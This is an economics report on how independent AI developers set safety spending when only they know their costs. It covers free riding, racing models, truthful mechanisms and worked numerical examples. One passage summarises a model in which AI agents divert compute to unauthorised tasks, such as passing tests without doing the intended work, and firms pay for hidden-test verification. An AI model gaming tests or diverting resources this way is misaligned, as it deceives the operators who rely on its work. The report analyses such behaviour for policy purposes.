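# Coordinating safety spending across independent AI developers who hold private cost information

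## The allocation problem and why safety costs are private

A handful of companies build the most advanced AI systems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry's computing power, counts OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta as the best resourced. Each is a *developer*, which here means a company that builds advanced AI models and controls its own budget. Each developer sets its own *safety spending*, which is the money, staff time and compute (the processing power of AI chips) it puts into making its systems less likely to cause harm.

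A central body could instead set each developer's level of safety, or divide a common budget of money or compute among the developers. Economists call such a body a *planner*, whether it is a regulator, a consortium of the companies or an outside funder. A planner can consider the harm an unsafe system would do to people who don't appear in any developer's accounts. But it has to decide with much less information about costs than the developers have.

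### What safety spending consists of

Some safety spending goes to training. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) describes companies that gather or generate data and train a model on it to avoid toxic language, unqualified advice and help with misconduct. In the paper, accidents fall as a power of the number of training examples, in line with the curves researchers have found for language models' errors in general. Such curves flatten as the amount of data grows. With an exponent of one half, halving the avoidable accidents takes four times the data, and halving them again takes sixteen times the original amount.

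Developers also pay for testing and safeguards. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The tests have also become harder to run well, since models more often distinguish a test from real use. Monitoring is a further cost. About 30,000 AI agents were working at once on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. One automatic system screens their actions before they take effect, another reviews the records afterwards, and about 50 high-priority cases a week go to human reviewers.

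The largest cost of safety work may be opportunity cost, which does not appear on any invoice. Chips running safety experiments cannot serve customers or train the next model at the same time, and a release delayed for safety work earns nothing until it ships. Anthropic says in the registration statement for its share offering that it has delayed releases for this reason (Gan, 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*).

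Gan's model suggests how much the cost of delay can vary. It covers a "takeoff period" between AI that automates coding and AI that outperforms top experts, which lasts 18 months in the baseline. Moving one percentage point of compute out of capability research (work that makes models more powerful) delays the end of that period by 0.11 months. The delay is 0.09 months for a developer that started with 65 percent of its compute in research, and 0.08 months where research speed responds only weakly to compute. Gan measures the harm in services lost to customers and leaves out the developer's profit, but a developer's own cost should vary for much the same reasons. Starting shares also differ, with estimates that Gan collects putting research and development at about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025, compared with roughly 60 percent at Anthropic in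 2025. The same safety work can therefore cost two developers different amounts, or cost one developer different amounts in successive years.

### What outsiders can see of it

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post, acknowledges that the world cannot see what is going on inside AI labs and offers some figures to address this. It reports that about 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development in a sample week in July went to safety.

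That number is better than nothing, but it is a poor measure of cost. When compute served safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability, according to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Another convention would have produced a higher figure, and neither would be wrong, because the two kinds of work overlap. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues point out in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that some safety measures advance capabilities and others require advanced capabilities. Anthropic acknowledges that a compute share also misses safety research that depends more on skilled people than on chips. There is no standard method for making different companies' figures comparable.

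Anthropic may not know the answer very precisely either. Gan observes that the 6 percent rests on best-effort labels for a single week, and that the company plans its compute as one pool rather than assessing it workload by workload. The assumption that only the developer knows its cost is therefore an idealisation, and it is safer to claim that the developer knows more about it than anyone else does.

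*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* infers AI companies' priorities from their publications and finds a marked downward trend in the safety share at Anthropic. The essay acknowledges that the underlying share may not have changed, since the company may have begun publishing more of its capabilities research. Access to internal information helps only up to a point. In November 2026, the nonprofit METR reported on the speed of Anthropic's research after seeing internal data and interviewing staff. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a response from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who wrote that the company had redacted a lot, partly because the details were commercially sensitive and partly because they might show others how to go faster. Those details concerned research speed, not safety costs, but much of what determines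 a safety cost, such as how the model works and what slows its training, is sensitive in the same way.

### Who decides, who pays and who knows

Arguments about central control of AI safety tend to conflate three questions: who decides how much safety a developer produces, who pays for it, and who knows what it costs. The answer can be a different party for each. If a law sets a minimum level of safety, the government decides that level, but the developer still pays for it and is still the one who knows the cost. A grant for safety research makes the funder pay and may not change who decides. Even "the developer pays" is imprecise, because the compute for safety has to be taken from another use, and Gan's paper is largely about whether to take it from customers or from capability research.

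The word "private" can also cause confusion because it has two senses. Blomquist and colleagues call safety costs private, meaning that the company bears them while everyone shares the benefits, so markets may supply too little safety. In this report, *private cost* means what a given amount of safety costs a developer, which only that developer knows. A cost can be private in one sense without the other. If a government reimbursed all safety spending, developers would no longer bear the cost, but only they would know what it should have been.

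Friedrich Hayek made the classic case for leaving decisions with those who hold the knowledge in his 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society". He was answering economists such as Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner, who had argued that a planning board with enough information could direct an entire economy by setting prices and production targets. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) recount in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that Hayek replied that no board could ever have the information. Much of what matters is "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", which is scattered among many people, often hard to put into words and soon out of date. An engineer's sense that a certain safeguard will require a month of retraining is one example.

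Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI weakens the argument in two ways. It turns tacit know-how into data that a company can store and send, and it lets a central office process far more of that data than human managers could. They model a headquarters and N local managers, each with an asset to run. Let λ be the factor by which joint direction multiplies the marginal value of a manager's effort, α the fraction of that value the manager could realise alone, and K the number of assets headquarters can keep track of. Central ownership is then certain to do better if

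λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With five managers and α = ½, if headquarters can follow all five assets, centralisation wins once joint direction multiplies the value of effort by more than 1.75. If it can follow only two, the threshold rises to about 4.4. Better AI lowers the threshold by raising K, the number of assets headquarters can follow. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig admit exceptions, including rare cases with little data and turbulent periods when quick local reactions matter. Frontier AI development seems to fit both descriptions.

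The reply also has a gap when applied to AI developers. In the model, headquarters can own knowledge once AI has codified it. That assumption fits a retail chain, whose head office already owns the tills, but a regulator does not own a developer's files. AI can make cost information easier to send, but a developer that expects its answers to affect its budget still has a reason to withhold or distort it.

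### A running example

A small numerical model makes it possible to compare arrangements on equal terms. A developer produces an amount x of safety. Each unit is worth 12 to society, and producing x units costs

θx²/2.

θ is the developer's *cost parameter*, and a higher θ means safety costs more. It is equally likely to be 1 or 3. The planner knows these odds, but only the developer knows the actual value. The square in the formula makes each additional unit cost more than the last, which is consistent with the flattening curves in Tsoy's model.

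*Net benefit* is the social value of the safety minus the cost of producing it, or 12x − θx²/2. The next unit costs about θx and is worth 12, so a developer should keep producing until θx reaches 12, which gives x = 12/θ. A low-cost developer (θ = 1) should produce 12 units, worth 144 at a cost of 72, for a net benefit of 72. A high-cost developer (θ = 3) should produce 4 units, worth 48 at a cost of 24, for a net benefit of 24. The average net benefit is 48. This is the *full-information optimum*, which a planner would achieve if it knew every developer's costs, and it is the benchmark for every arrangement.

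A planner who confuses the two developers can leave society worse off than if no safety work were done. Suppose the planner asks for 4 units from the low-cost developer and 12 from the high-cost one. The first yields a net benefit of 40 and the second a loss of 72, for an average of −16.

A planner can use the same arithmetic to divide a fixed budget between a low-cost and a high-cost developer. Whatever the budget's size, the next unit of safety should cost both developers the same. The low-cost developer should therefore produce three times as much safety as the high-cost one, which requires three quarters of the money.

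To describe a developer that decides alone, we also need its *captured share*, β, which is the fraction of the social benefit of its safety work that it receives. If β is ¼, a unit of safety work worth 12 to society is worth 3 to the company that pays for it. The share is probably above zero. Anthropic's registration statement, quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, warns that the company may have to withdraw or retrain models already in use at significant expense, and a developer that prevents this keeps the saving. The share is probably also below one. Tsoy finds that a company supplying a model to other businesses may invest too little in the model's safety because its fees do not return all the value that the investment creates. That result concerns everyday errors. In a catastrophe, far more of the harm would fall on people who have no dealings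 with the developer.

The example assumes that each developer's safety adds to a total, so a unit from one developer is worth 12 whatever the others do. This assumption fails in a *weakest-link* situation, where the least safe developer determines overall safety.

### The arrangements to compare

Under *independent choice*, each developer sets its own safety spending, knowing its own cost. Under *central allocation*, a planner with more or less information sets each developer's safety level or its share of a common budget. A price is an intermediate option, since the planner sets the price and each developer chooses its own spending in response.

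| Arrangement | Who decides the amount | Who pays | What becomes of the developer's knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent choice | The developer | The developer | The developer acts on it |
| Uniform rule | The planner, with one level for all | The developer | Nobody uses it |
| Price | The developer, at a rate the planner sets | The developer bears the cost and the planner pays for each unit | The developer acts on it and need not disclose it |
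| Unpaid reports | The planner, after asking about costs | The developer or a common budget | The developer reports it, truthfully or not |
| Paid reports | The planner, after asking about costs | The planner, including a payment for truth | The developer reports it, and truth pays best |

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested something close to a uniform rule, with minimum compute shares for each leading developer. A companion paper by Gan, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), gives these shares as 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research. Such a minimum sets how much compute goes into safety but not how much safety results, and a quarter of the compute will produce more safety at one developer than at another. The White House accord that several AI companies signed in September 2026 sets no safety share.

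A planner that pays for cost reports may offer a *menu*, a fixed set of options that each pair an amount of safety with a payment. Each developer's choice from the menu reveals its cost. A *truthful mechanism* is a set of rules under which each developer does best by reporting its real cost. It depends on *commitment*, the planner's ability to bind itself in advance to how it will use the reports, because a developer won't answer honestly if it expects the planner to use the answer against it. A truthful mechanism also costs the planner money, because a low-cost developer could pass itself off as a high-cost one. The extra payment that developer keeps because only it knows its cost is its *information rent*.

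### Where the theory comes from

Most of the tools are decades old and come from economics. The theory of public goods explains why each party may leave the work to the others. Blomquist and colleagues trace it to Paul Samuelson's papers of the 1950s and Mancur Olson's 1965 book *The Logic of Collective Action*. The economics of regulation deals with rules and prices for firms whose costs a regulator cannot observe. Mechanism design is the study of rules that lead people to reveal what only they know.

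Models of AI races form a separate literature. Gan's survey of them goes back to "Racing to the Precipice" (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, and highlights a 2026 paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, in which firms or a planner divide resources once between speed and safety. Another of Gan's papers, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), examines how much faster competing labs develop AI than they would under a common rule. Work of this kind is strong on rivalry but contains much less about who has what information.

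As of early December 2026, no paper appears to combine private safety costs, a shared compute budget and strategic reports in one model. Tsoy models competing firms that invest in safety, but gives them all the same costs. Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles show that taxes fall short when developers hold different beliefs about risk, which is a difference in opinion, not cost. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) applies mechanism design to AI safety, but the party with private information is the AI model, not the company that built it. Gan's allocation paper comes closest on compute, but it has only one regulated lab, and the regulator needs no reports from it. Gan lists the lab's lack of any private objective as one limitation of the analysis.

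## What each developer spends when it decides alone

A developer that decides alone weighs what safety work costs it against what the work brings back to it. In the running example it receives 12β for each unit of safety, and the next unit costs about θx. It therefore stops where θx = 12β, which gives

x = 12β/θ.

Society still gains the full 12 from every unit, so net benefit is 12x − θx²/2 at this lower x, or (72/θ)(2β − β²). Averaging over the two equally likely values of θ gives

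48(2β − β²).

| Captured share β | Units from the low-cost developer | Units from the high-cost developer | Average net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 3 | 1 | 21 |
| ½ | 6 | 2 | 36 |
| ¾ | 9 | 3 | 45 |
| 1 | 12 | 4 | 48 |

When β = ½, the low-cost developer produces three times as much safety as the high-cost one, which is the ratio a fully informed planner would choose. Together they produce eight units for 24, the lowest possible cost for that total. Splitting the eight units evenly would cost 32. Neither developer had to tell anyone its costs. This illustrates Hayek's argument, which in this example is exactly right about who should do the work.

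The two developers stop at eight units, half the optimum of sixteen, because half the value of each further unit would go to other people. The loss per developer is 48(1 − β)², where β is the share of the benefit that the developer captures. Because of the square, raising β from ¼ to ½ cuts the loss by 15, while raising it from ¾ to 1 cuts it by only 3. A planner can therefore improve little on what developers choose alone if they already capture most of the benefit of their safety work.

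The correct sorting also depends on both developers having the same β. Suppose the low-cost developer captures ¼ and the high-cost one ¾. Both then produce 3 units, and average net benefit falls to 27, although the average captured share is still ½. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* describes an extreme version. Two people maintain a system whose reliability depends on their total effort, and each unit of effort has a constant cost. The person with the higher ratio of benefit to cost does all the work, so someone who values reliability highly can end up doing all of it even when the other person could do it at lower cost.

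### What raises or lowers the captured share

Customers who pay for safety raise β. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Fortune that enterprises want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). Amodei has an incentive to say this because his company may soon sell shares, but the claim is plausible for failures that a customer would notice, such as an agent deleting the wrong files. It is less plausible for slow or hidden harms. The New Republic reports that Anthropic concedes in a filing that regular use of its product could affect mental health, cognitive development and social behaviour in ways "not yet fully understood". Someone choosing between two chatbots therefore can't reward the company that better limits these effects.

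Reputation, too, only gives a developer a reason to spend on safety if people know whom to blame. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* argues that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Its example is AI-generated intimate images made without the subject's consent. The victims may never have been customers of the company whose system produced the images, so they may be unable to respond by taking their business elsewhere.

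Liability could make the developer count the harm to such victims. If courts made a developer pay for all the harm it caused, β would be 1. Anthropic warns investors in its IPO filing that people could sue it over harm from its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. But a court cannot collect more than a company has, and the same filing mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, add that insurance and liability may not produce an efficient outcome when each party's risk depends on what the others do.

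Courts would also need to know a lot about costs. In Varian's model, when efforts add up, the fine for a failure should fall on whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost. When the weakest effort decides the outcome, making the parties pay for every failure does not work in general. The court has to set a standard of due care, and the right standard depends on both parties' costs, which outsiders do not know.

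For catastrophic risk, β is low but probably not zero, because a disaster would hurt the developer too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two competitors, each of which loses D if a deployment ends in ruin. A company deciding whether to deploy counts only its own D, while a planner counts 2D. β would therefore be ½ if the two companies were the only potential victims, and it is lower because other people would also suffer losses. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show that firms interested only in profit may still restrain themselves when a disaster is likely enough and would end every firm's profits. They note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also counted society's losses.

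β falls when rivals can copy a developer's safety findings. Suppose a developer's technique also works for a competitor, so that each unit is worth 24 to society instead of 12, while the developer still receives 6. The developer produces the same amount as before, but its captured share falls from ½ to ¼ because the optimum has doubled. The average net benefit is now 84 out of a possible 192. Copying has made society better off but widened the gap between what developers do and what they should do. If the technique was also a selling point, copying reduces the developer's own reward, so the developer produces less than before.

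*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that AI safety research is prone to this problem. The research produces mostly intangible knowledge, which spreads easily, and the developer must pay for it before knowing what it will yield. Public research grants are the standard remedy. The paper suggests a less conventional one, which is to make developers buy insurance from a mutual, an insurer that they own together. Because the mutual would profit from fewer accidents at any of them, requiring developers to join would in effect force them into a joint venture on safety research.

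### When customers pay for safety

Tsoy's October 2026 model shows how a market could fund safety. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The provider decides how much safety data to collect, then bargains with each agency over the fee. Each agency can add its own safety training before competing for travellers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency loses reputation or faces a penalty. The provider bears none of these losses directly and invests in safety only because a safer language model earns a higher fee.

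Competition among the agencies makes them invest *more* in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals, and it has no reason to take their losses into account. Suppose accidents fall with the square root of the amount of data, and the agencies' services are close substitutes (0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical). Tsoy's formulas then imply that two agencies aim for about 1.4 times the data that would maximise the industry's profit, and five agencies for about 2.4 times. In effect, each agency's captured share is above one, because part of its reward is profit taken from competitors. In the running example, a β of 1.5 would waste as much as a β of ½.

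Competition does not necessarily make AI too safe. Industry profit leaves out consumers, and Tsoy's main measure of welfare does not directly count the harm that accidents do to them. Tsoy also finds that tougher competition can reduce total safety investment, because more rivals mean thinner profits.

Frontier developers are in the provider's position, where fees return only part of the gain from safety work. With a flat subscription fee, that share equals the provider's bargaining power, so it is closely related to β. Suppose the provider has half the bargaining power, customers do some safety training themselves, and the usefulness of the provider's data to them grows with the square root of its amount. The provider then collects about a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. Tsoy argues, less formally, that adding rival providers would lower fees but barely change safety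 investment, as long as switching is costly for customers.

Each customer free rides on the provider, cutting its own safety training by exactly as much as the provider's work contributes. Until the provider has completely replaced its customers' efforts, its extra spending saves them money but makes nobody safer. A planner that saw only the provider's budget would mistakenly think safety was improving.

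Liability may also fail to increase safety spending. If the law moves part of an existing liability from customers to the provider, the provider raises its fee to match, and safety investment doesn't change. New liability strengthens the incentive to prevent accidents, but it also makes the business less profitable. Tsoy finds that when safety spending does little to prevent accidents, the lost profit outweighs the stronger incentive and investment falls.

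### When more checking does not help

The running example leaves out wages and prices. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, shows what can happen when they respond to safety spending. In the model, firms give computing capacity to AI agents, which divert some of it to unauthorised tasks, such as passing tests without doing the intended work. As agents across the economy divert more capacity, a loss that affects everyone becomes more likely. Firms can pay for verification, such as hidden tests, to reduce the agents' incentive to divert capacity.

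Firms may buy too much verification, even though one would expect them to buy too little because part of the benefit goes to others. A firm that verifies more gets more useful work from its agents and expects to hire more people to work alongside them at the going wage. But if every firm does this, there are no extra people to hire. Wages rise, useful AI work becomes less profitable, and some of the diversion returns, so each firm gains less than it expected. In a version of the model without the common loss, a small coordinated cut in verification would make people better off.

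When the common loss is included again, verification also makes that loss less likely and gives agents more reason to do useful work, benefits that no single firm counts. These benefits may or may not outweigh the negative wage effect. Applying the formulas to Pinter's numerical example gives a wage effect of about −0.006 on the welfare scale and two risk effects totaling about +0.024, so more verification still raises welfare there. The surprising result is possible, but Pinter does not present it as the usual case.

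A firmer result is that welfare rises if firms shift a little spending from AI capacity to verification, provided that the feedback from risk to diversion is not too strong. Better control makes up for the smaller capacity, so useful output does not fall, and the agents divert less. Someone judging a developer's safety budget should therefore ask what the developer gave up to fund it. However, the firms in Pinter's model use AI rather than build it, and all firms in a sector have the same costs, so we cannot use the result to determine which developer should do more.

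### How separate efforts combine

Whether one developer's safety work can substitute for another's depends on how their efforts combine. In the running example, efforts add up and each unit is worth the same whatever the total, so no developer reacts to what its rivals spend. Each developer underspends only because it ignores the benefit to others. If additional units become less valuable as the total grows, a developer also has reason to cut back when others do more.

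*How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) models two players who each try to protect a common system, where one success is enough to protect both. Two developers looking for the same safety technique are in a similar position. Success is worth V to each player, and a probability x of succeeding costs cx²/2. A player on its own would choose x = V/c, but when the other player is also trying, each chooses x = V/(V + c). If V is a quarter of c, each player's chance of success drops from 25 percent to 20 percent, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 36 percent. A planner who valued the benefit to both would have each aim for a one-third chance of success, which raises the joint chance to 56 percent.

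In a weakest-link situation, suppose the lower of the two developers' safety levels is worth 24 per unit to society, which is still 12 per developer, and each developer receives 6. The high-cost developer stops at 2 units, as before. The low-cost developer would have gone to 6, but it also stops at 2 because anything above that adds no value. Both could also stop at a lower level, since neither gains by raising its level alone. A planner who knew both costs would want 6 units from each. That would cost the low-cost developer 18 and the high-cost developer 54, so three quarters of the spending should go to the high-cost developer. When efforts add up, that share should go to the low-cost developer instead.

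The number of developers also matters. Varian finds that as people with different costs join, reliability rises if it depends on their total effort, because the group is more likely to include someone with low costs. Reliability falls if it depends on the lowest individual effort, because the group is also more likely to include someone with high costs.

Separate developers may also create independent risks, any one of which could cause a disaster. Suppose one developer has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster and another has a 1 percent chance. The chance of avoiding both is 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891, so the total risk is 10.9 percent. Halving the first developer's risk lowers the total to about 6 percent, while eliminating the second developer's risk lowers it only to 10 percent.

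The total risk is still very nearly the sum of the developers' risks, as in the running example, but the safer developer now runs out of risk to remove. Suppose safety also costs less at that developer. A planner who sent the money to the lowest bidder would reduce the total risk by 0.9 percentage points, and then there would be no risk left to remove there. Halving the other developer's risk would reduce the total by five and a half times as much, so it is worth up to five and a half times the price. To divide a budget well, the planner would therefore need to know how dangerous each developer is as well as every developer's costs.

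Independent risks also change how developers react to each other. If nine rivals each carry a 10 percent risk, a developer that cuts its own risk by one percentage point lowers the total by only about 0.4 points, because a rival may well cause a disaster anyway. In the 2003 version of *Interdependent Security*, whose first case is airline security, Kunreuther and Heal show that the incentive to protect oneself can approach zero as the number of unprotected others grows. When the parties are identical, there are often two stable outcomes, one where everyone invests and one where nobody does. Careful rivals give a developer *more* reason to be careful, the reverse of free riding. The remedy also differs, since getting a few developers to invest first may bring the rest along.

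In the model in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), the best developer to subsidise depends partly on whether disaster risk comes only from the winner of a race or from all the competitors. Nobody has established how developers' safety efforts combine in frontier AI, and the answer probably differs between kinds of safety work. A published technique resembles the case where one success is enough, while dangerous models at several companies look more like independent risks.

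### How far the free-riding argument goes

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the usual argument that developers have an incentive to free-ride on each other's safety investments, so they don't take measures that would benefit everyone. This is a good argument about shared benefits, but a weak one where safety work mainly protects the developer's own product. Training that stops one company's chatbot from giving dangerous medical advice does nothing for a competitor's chatbot, so the competitor can't free-ride on it.

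The pattern of spending fits this distinction. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that developers invest heavily in alignment research, safeguards and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). It finds no comparable effort to model or reduce correlated failures, in which many AI agents go wrong together. Its guess is that no more than fifty people in the world work full-time on failures that emerge among multiple agents. No single firm has enough incentive to fund such work, because everyone would benefit from it. A new field can be small for other reasons, however, and the paper argues that insurers should fill the gap, which could bias its account. Still, this is the kind of work that the free-riding argument predicts firms will underfund.

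A developer can spend heavily on the safety of its own product and still spend too little. With β = ½, the two developers in the running example spend 18 and 6, while the optimal amounts are 72 and 24. Both would look committed to safety while spending a quarter of what they should.

Laboratory experiments give the argument some qualified support. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, start by observing that people free ride far less than traditional theory predicts, and suggest that efforts often do not simply add up. In their experiments, as they expected, people free rode least when the weakest contribution set the result and most when only the best one counted. If this carries over to AI developers, they will be most tempted to leave the search for new safety techniques to one another, and less tempted to neglect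 a standard that fails as soon as one of them falls short.

Anthropic's filing offers a small test of the same idea. By Zvi Mowshowitz's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the company will accept outside evaluators inside its offices on its own, but will slow the development of more powerful models only if the whole industry does. Evaluators cost relatively little and help the company find faults in its product. A company that slows down alone bears all the losses in sales and competitive position, while everyone shares whatever safety the delay provides.

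## How racing raises the private cost of safety

So far, a developer's cost of safety has depended only on its own cost parameter and on how much safety it produces. In a race, the cost also includes falling behind competitors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors.

One extra term puts this into the running example. Suppose two developers compete, and each unit of safety by which one exceeds the other costs it 3 in customers and position. If a developer produces x units and its rival produces y, its private cost is

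θx²/2 + 3(x − y).

With a captured share of ½, the developer still receives 6 per unit, but racing raises the cost of the next unit to θx + 3, so the developer stops at x = 3/θ. The low-cost developer produces 3 units instead of 6, and the high-cost developer produces 1 instead of 2. Average net benefit falls from 36 to 21, the same as if the captured share had dropped to ¼.

One developer gains whatever the other loses through the extra term, so lost ground is a cost to the developer but not to society. A planner that added up the developers' own cost estimates would wrongly count this transfer between companies as a real expense. The term also depends on y, and it disappears if both developers produce the same amount of safety. A developer can therefore know its θ perfectly and still not know what 4 units of safety will cost it, because it doesn't know what its rival will do.

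A central allocator that divides safety work efficiently puts the low-cost developer at a disadvantage in the race. The full-information optimum assigns 12 units to the low-cost developer and 4 to the high-cost one, so the low-cost developer would lose 24 by falling behind. Assigning both the same amount would leave their relative positions unchanged but waste money.

### Speed against safety

"Racing to the Precipice" (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and decides once how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the winner's safety level is the chance that its AI causes no disaster. A team with a comfortable lead can keep some safety and still win, but teams with similar capability each gain by cutting safety.

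*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) adds market structure by modeling firms that race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive work at or above human level. Each firm splits scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the risk of what the paper calls doom. If more firms share the same industry-wide pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed and doom becomes more likely once AGI arrives.

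A model much simpler than theirs shows how this can happen. The industry has 1.8 units of resources, divided equally among the firms. A firm's chance of winning is its share of all spending on speed. The chance that its AGI is safe equals the amount it spends on safety, so spending 0.45 gives a 45 percent chance. Winning safely is worth 1 to the winner, and every firm loses 1 if doom occurs, whoever causes it. The results below assume that each firm does the best it can given what the others do.

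| Number of firms | Share of resources spent on speed | Chance of doom | Value to a firm of reaching AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 28% | +0.44 |
| 3 | 25% | 55% | −0.10 |
| 4 | 27% | 67% | −0.35 |

Most of the extra risk of doom in the sketch comes from splitting safety spending among separate projects, each of which protects only its own system. The shift towards speed, the mechanism Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues stress, adds a little more.

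The last column changes sign between two firms and three. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size in their own model. Above that size, the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for firms, but they race anyway.

A firm stays in the race despite an expected loss because it would expect a larger loss if it quit. With three firms in the sketch, a firm that quits expects −0.55, because the other two carry on and it suffers any doom they cause. A firm that stays in expects −0.40, because it has a one-third chance of winning. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the authors work, Dziuda likewise explains that a catastrophe hits a firm whether or not it is in the market, so it may as well take part.

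In the sketch, whether a firm gains by shifting money from speed to safety also depends on whether its rivals do the same. If one of the three firms moves half of its speed spending to safety, its expected payoff falls from −0.40 to −0.43. If all three do so, each firm's expected payoff rises to −0.30. UChicago Harris reports Bueno de Mesquita's conclusion that firms calling for industry-wide rules need not be acting out of public spirit, since common constraints relieve the pressure on them to sacrifice safety.

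The sketch can't show the effect of extra resources because it leaves out arrival dates. In the full model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether this raises or lowers the risk of doom depends on which side of the critical market size the number of firms falls. When there are few firms, more resources can make AGI safer because developers can spend on safety as well as speed. A limit on computing power could therefore raise the risk in a concentrated industry and lower it in a crowded one.

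To use this result, a planner would have to know which side of the cutoff the industry is on. In the sketch, halving the loss from doom moves the cutoff from between two and three firms to between three and four. Nobody can measure that loss, or the value of winning, well enough to tell which side the five or so leading developers are on. The puzzle also applies to countries. Tan (2025) observes in *The Suicide Region* that the standard theory of investment under uncertainty predicts delay, while the United States and China are speeding up.

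### When firms pace themselves

Firms in these models decide once and cannot react to each other. Real developers watch each other, and some of their leaders say they would slow down if others did too. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked about pausing if every competitor did too, and answered "I think so". Anthropic's Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Developers lose nothing by making such statements, and Fudenberg and Koh study in two papers when the statements would be believable.

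In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can adjust how fast they advance their capabilities at every moment. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or of society's preparations, rises at a steady rate below the firms' top speed. While the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, a disaster could occur that would end both firms' profits.

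Suppose a year of full-speed development raises a firm's own profits by 10 percent and lowers its rival's by 6 percent. Profits then grow by about 4 percent a year when both firms race. If safety advances at half of top speed, profits grow by 2 percent a year when both firms keep pace with it. When the risk above the threshold is constant, the formulas imply that each firm prefers both keeping pace to both racing once that risk exceeds 2 percent a year, which is the growth they give up by slowing down.

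Firms may race even when they all prefer pacing. Only racing is stable when the risk is low, and only pacing is stable when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, both are stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. A firm that expects its rival to race gains little safety by holding back, because the leader's capability determines the danger to both. Pacing is easier to sustain when safety progress is faster and firms are more patient, but firms may still race even if safety progress is close to top speed.

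The other paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), takes a harder case, in which a firm that stops cannot start again. The danger comes from advancing the technology and ends when both firms have stopped. Each firm decides whether to take the next step as if its rival were not advancing. With the profit figures above, both firms would be better off stopping once the risk passes 4 percent a year, but each continues until the risk reaches 10 percent, the growth in its own profits. The 6-point gap is the part of the incentive that comes from taking business from the rival.

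The firms stop at that point if each sees the other's decision immediately. If each learns of the other's decision only after a long delay, they may never stop, and disaster is then certain. If each firm strongly doubts that its rival is the kind that would ever stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

Voluntary pacing of either kind offers nothing to people harmed by a product whose maker stays in business.

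### How large the effect might be

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan tries to quantify what a lab loses by falling behind its rivals. Three labs with fixed safety effort each choose what share of their compute goes to capability research. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three labs' stakes, and a lab that arrives earlier has better odds of winning a commercial prize. In the model, racing labs complete the takeoff period in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule on research shares, set to maximise the labs' joint payoff, would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4 percent.

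At racing speed, another month of delay would reduce the cumulative hazard (the monthly risks added together) by 0.083, yet the labs refuse it. Impatience, together with the fact that each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds, explains why a lab would refuse a month's delay for a reduction of up to 0.0075, about one eleventh as much. The only other deterrent in the model is the contest for the prize. By this accounting, the prospect of losing ground in that contest is responsible for about nine tenths of the reduction in hazard that a lab would require before accepting another month's delay.

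That figure deserves some suspicion, because Gan did not measure how many customers a late lab loses. Gan assumes that labs put half of their compute into research, then sets the contest's strength to whatever would lead them to do so. Labs would also race hard under a weaker contest if they privately thought the danger was smaller. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan describes them as judgments, not estimates.

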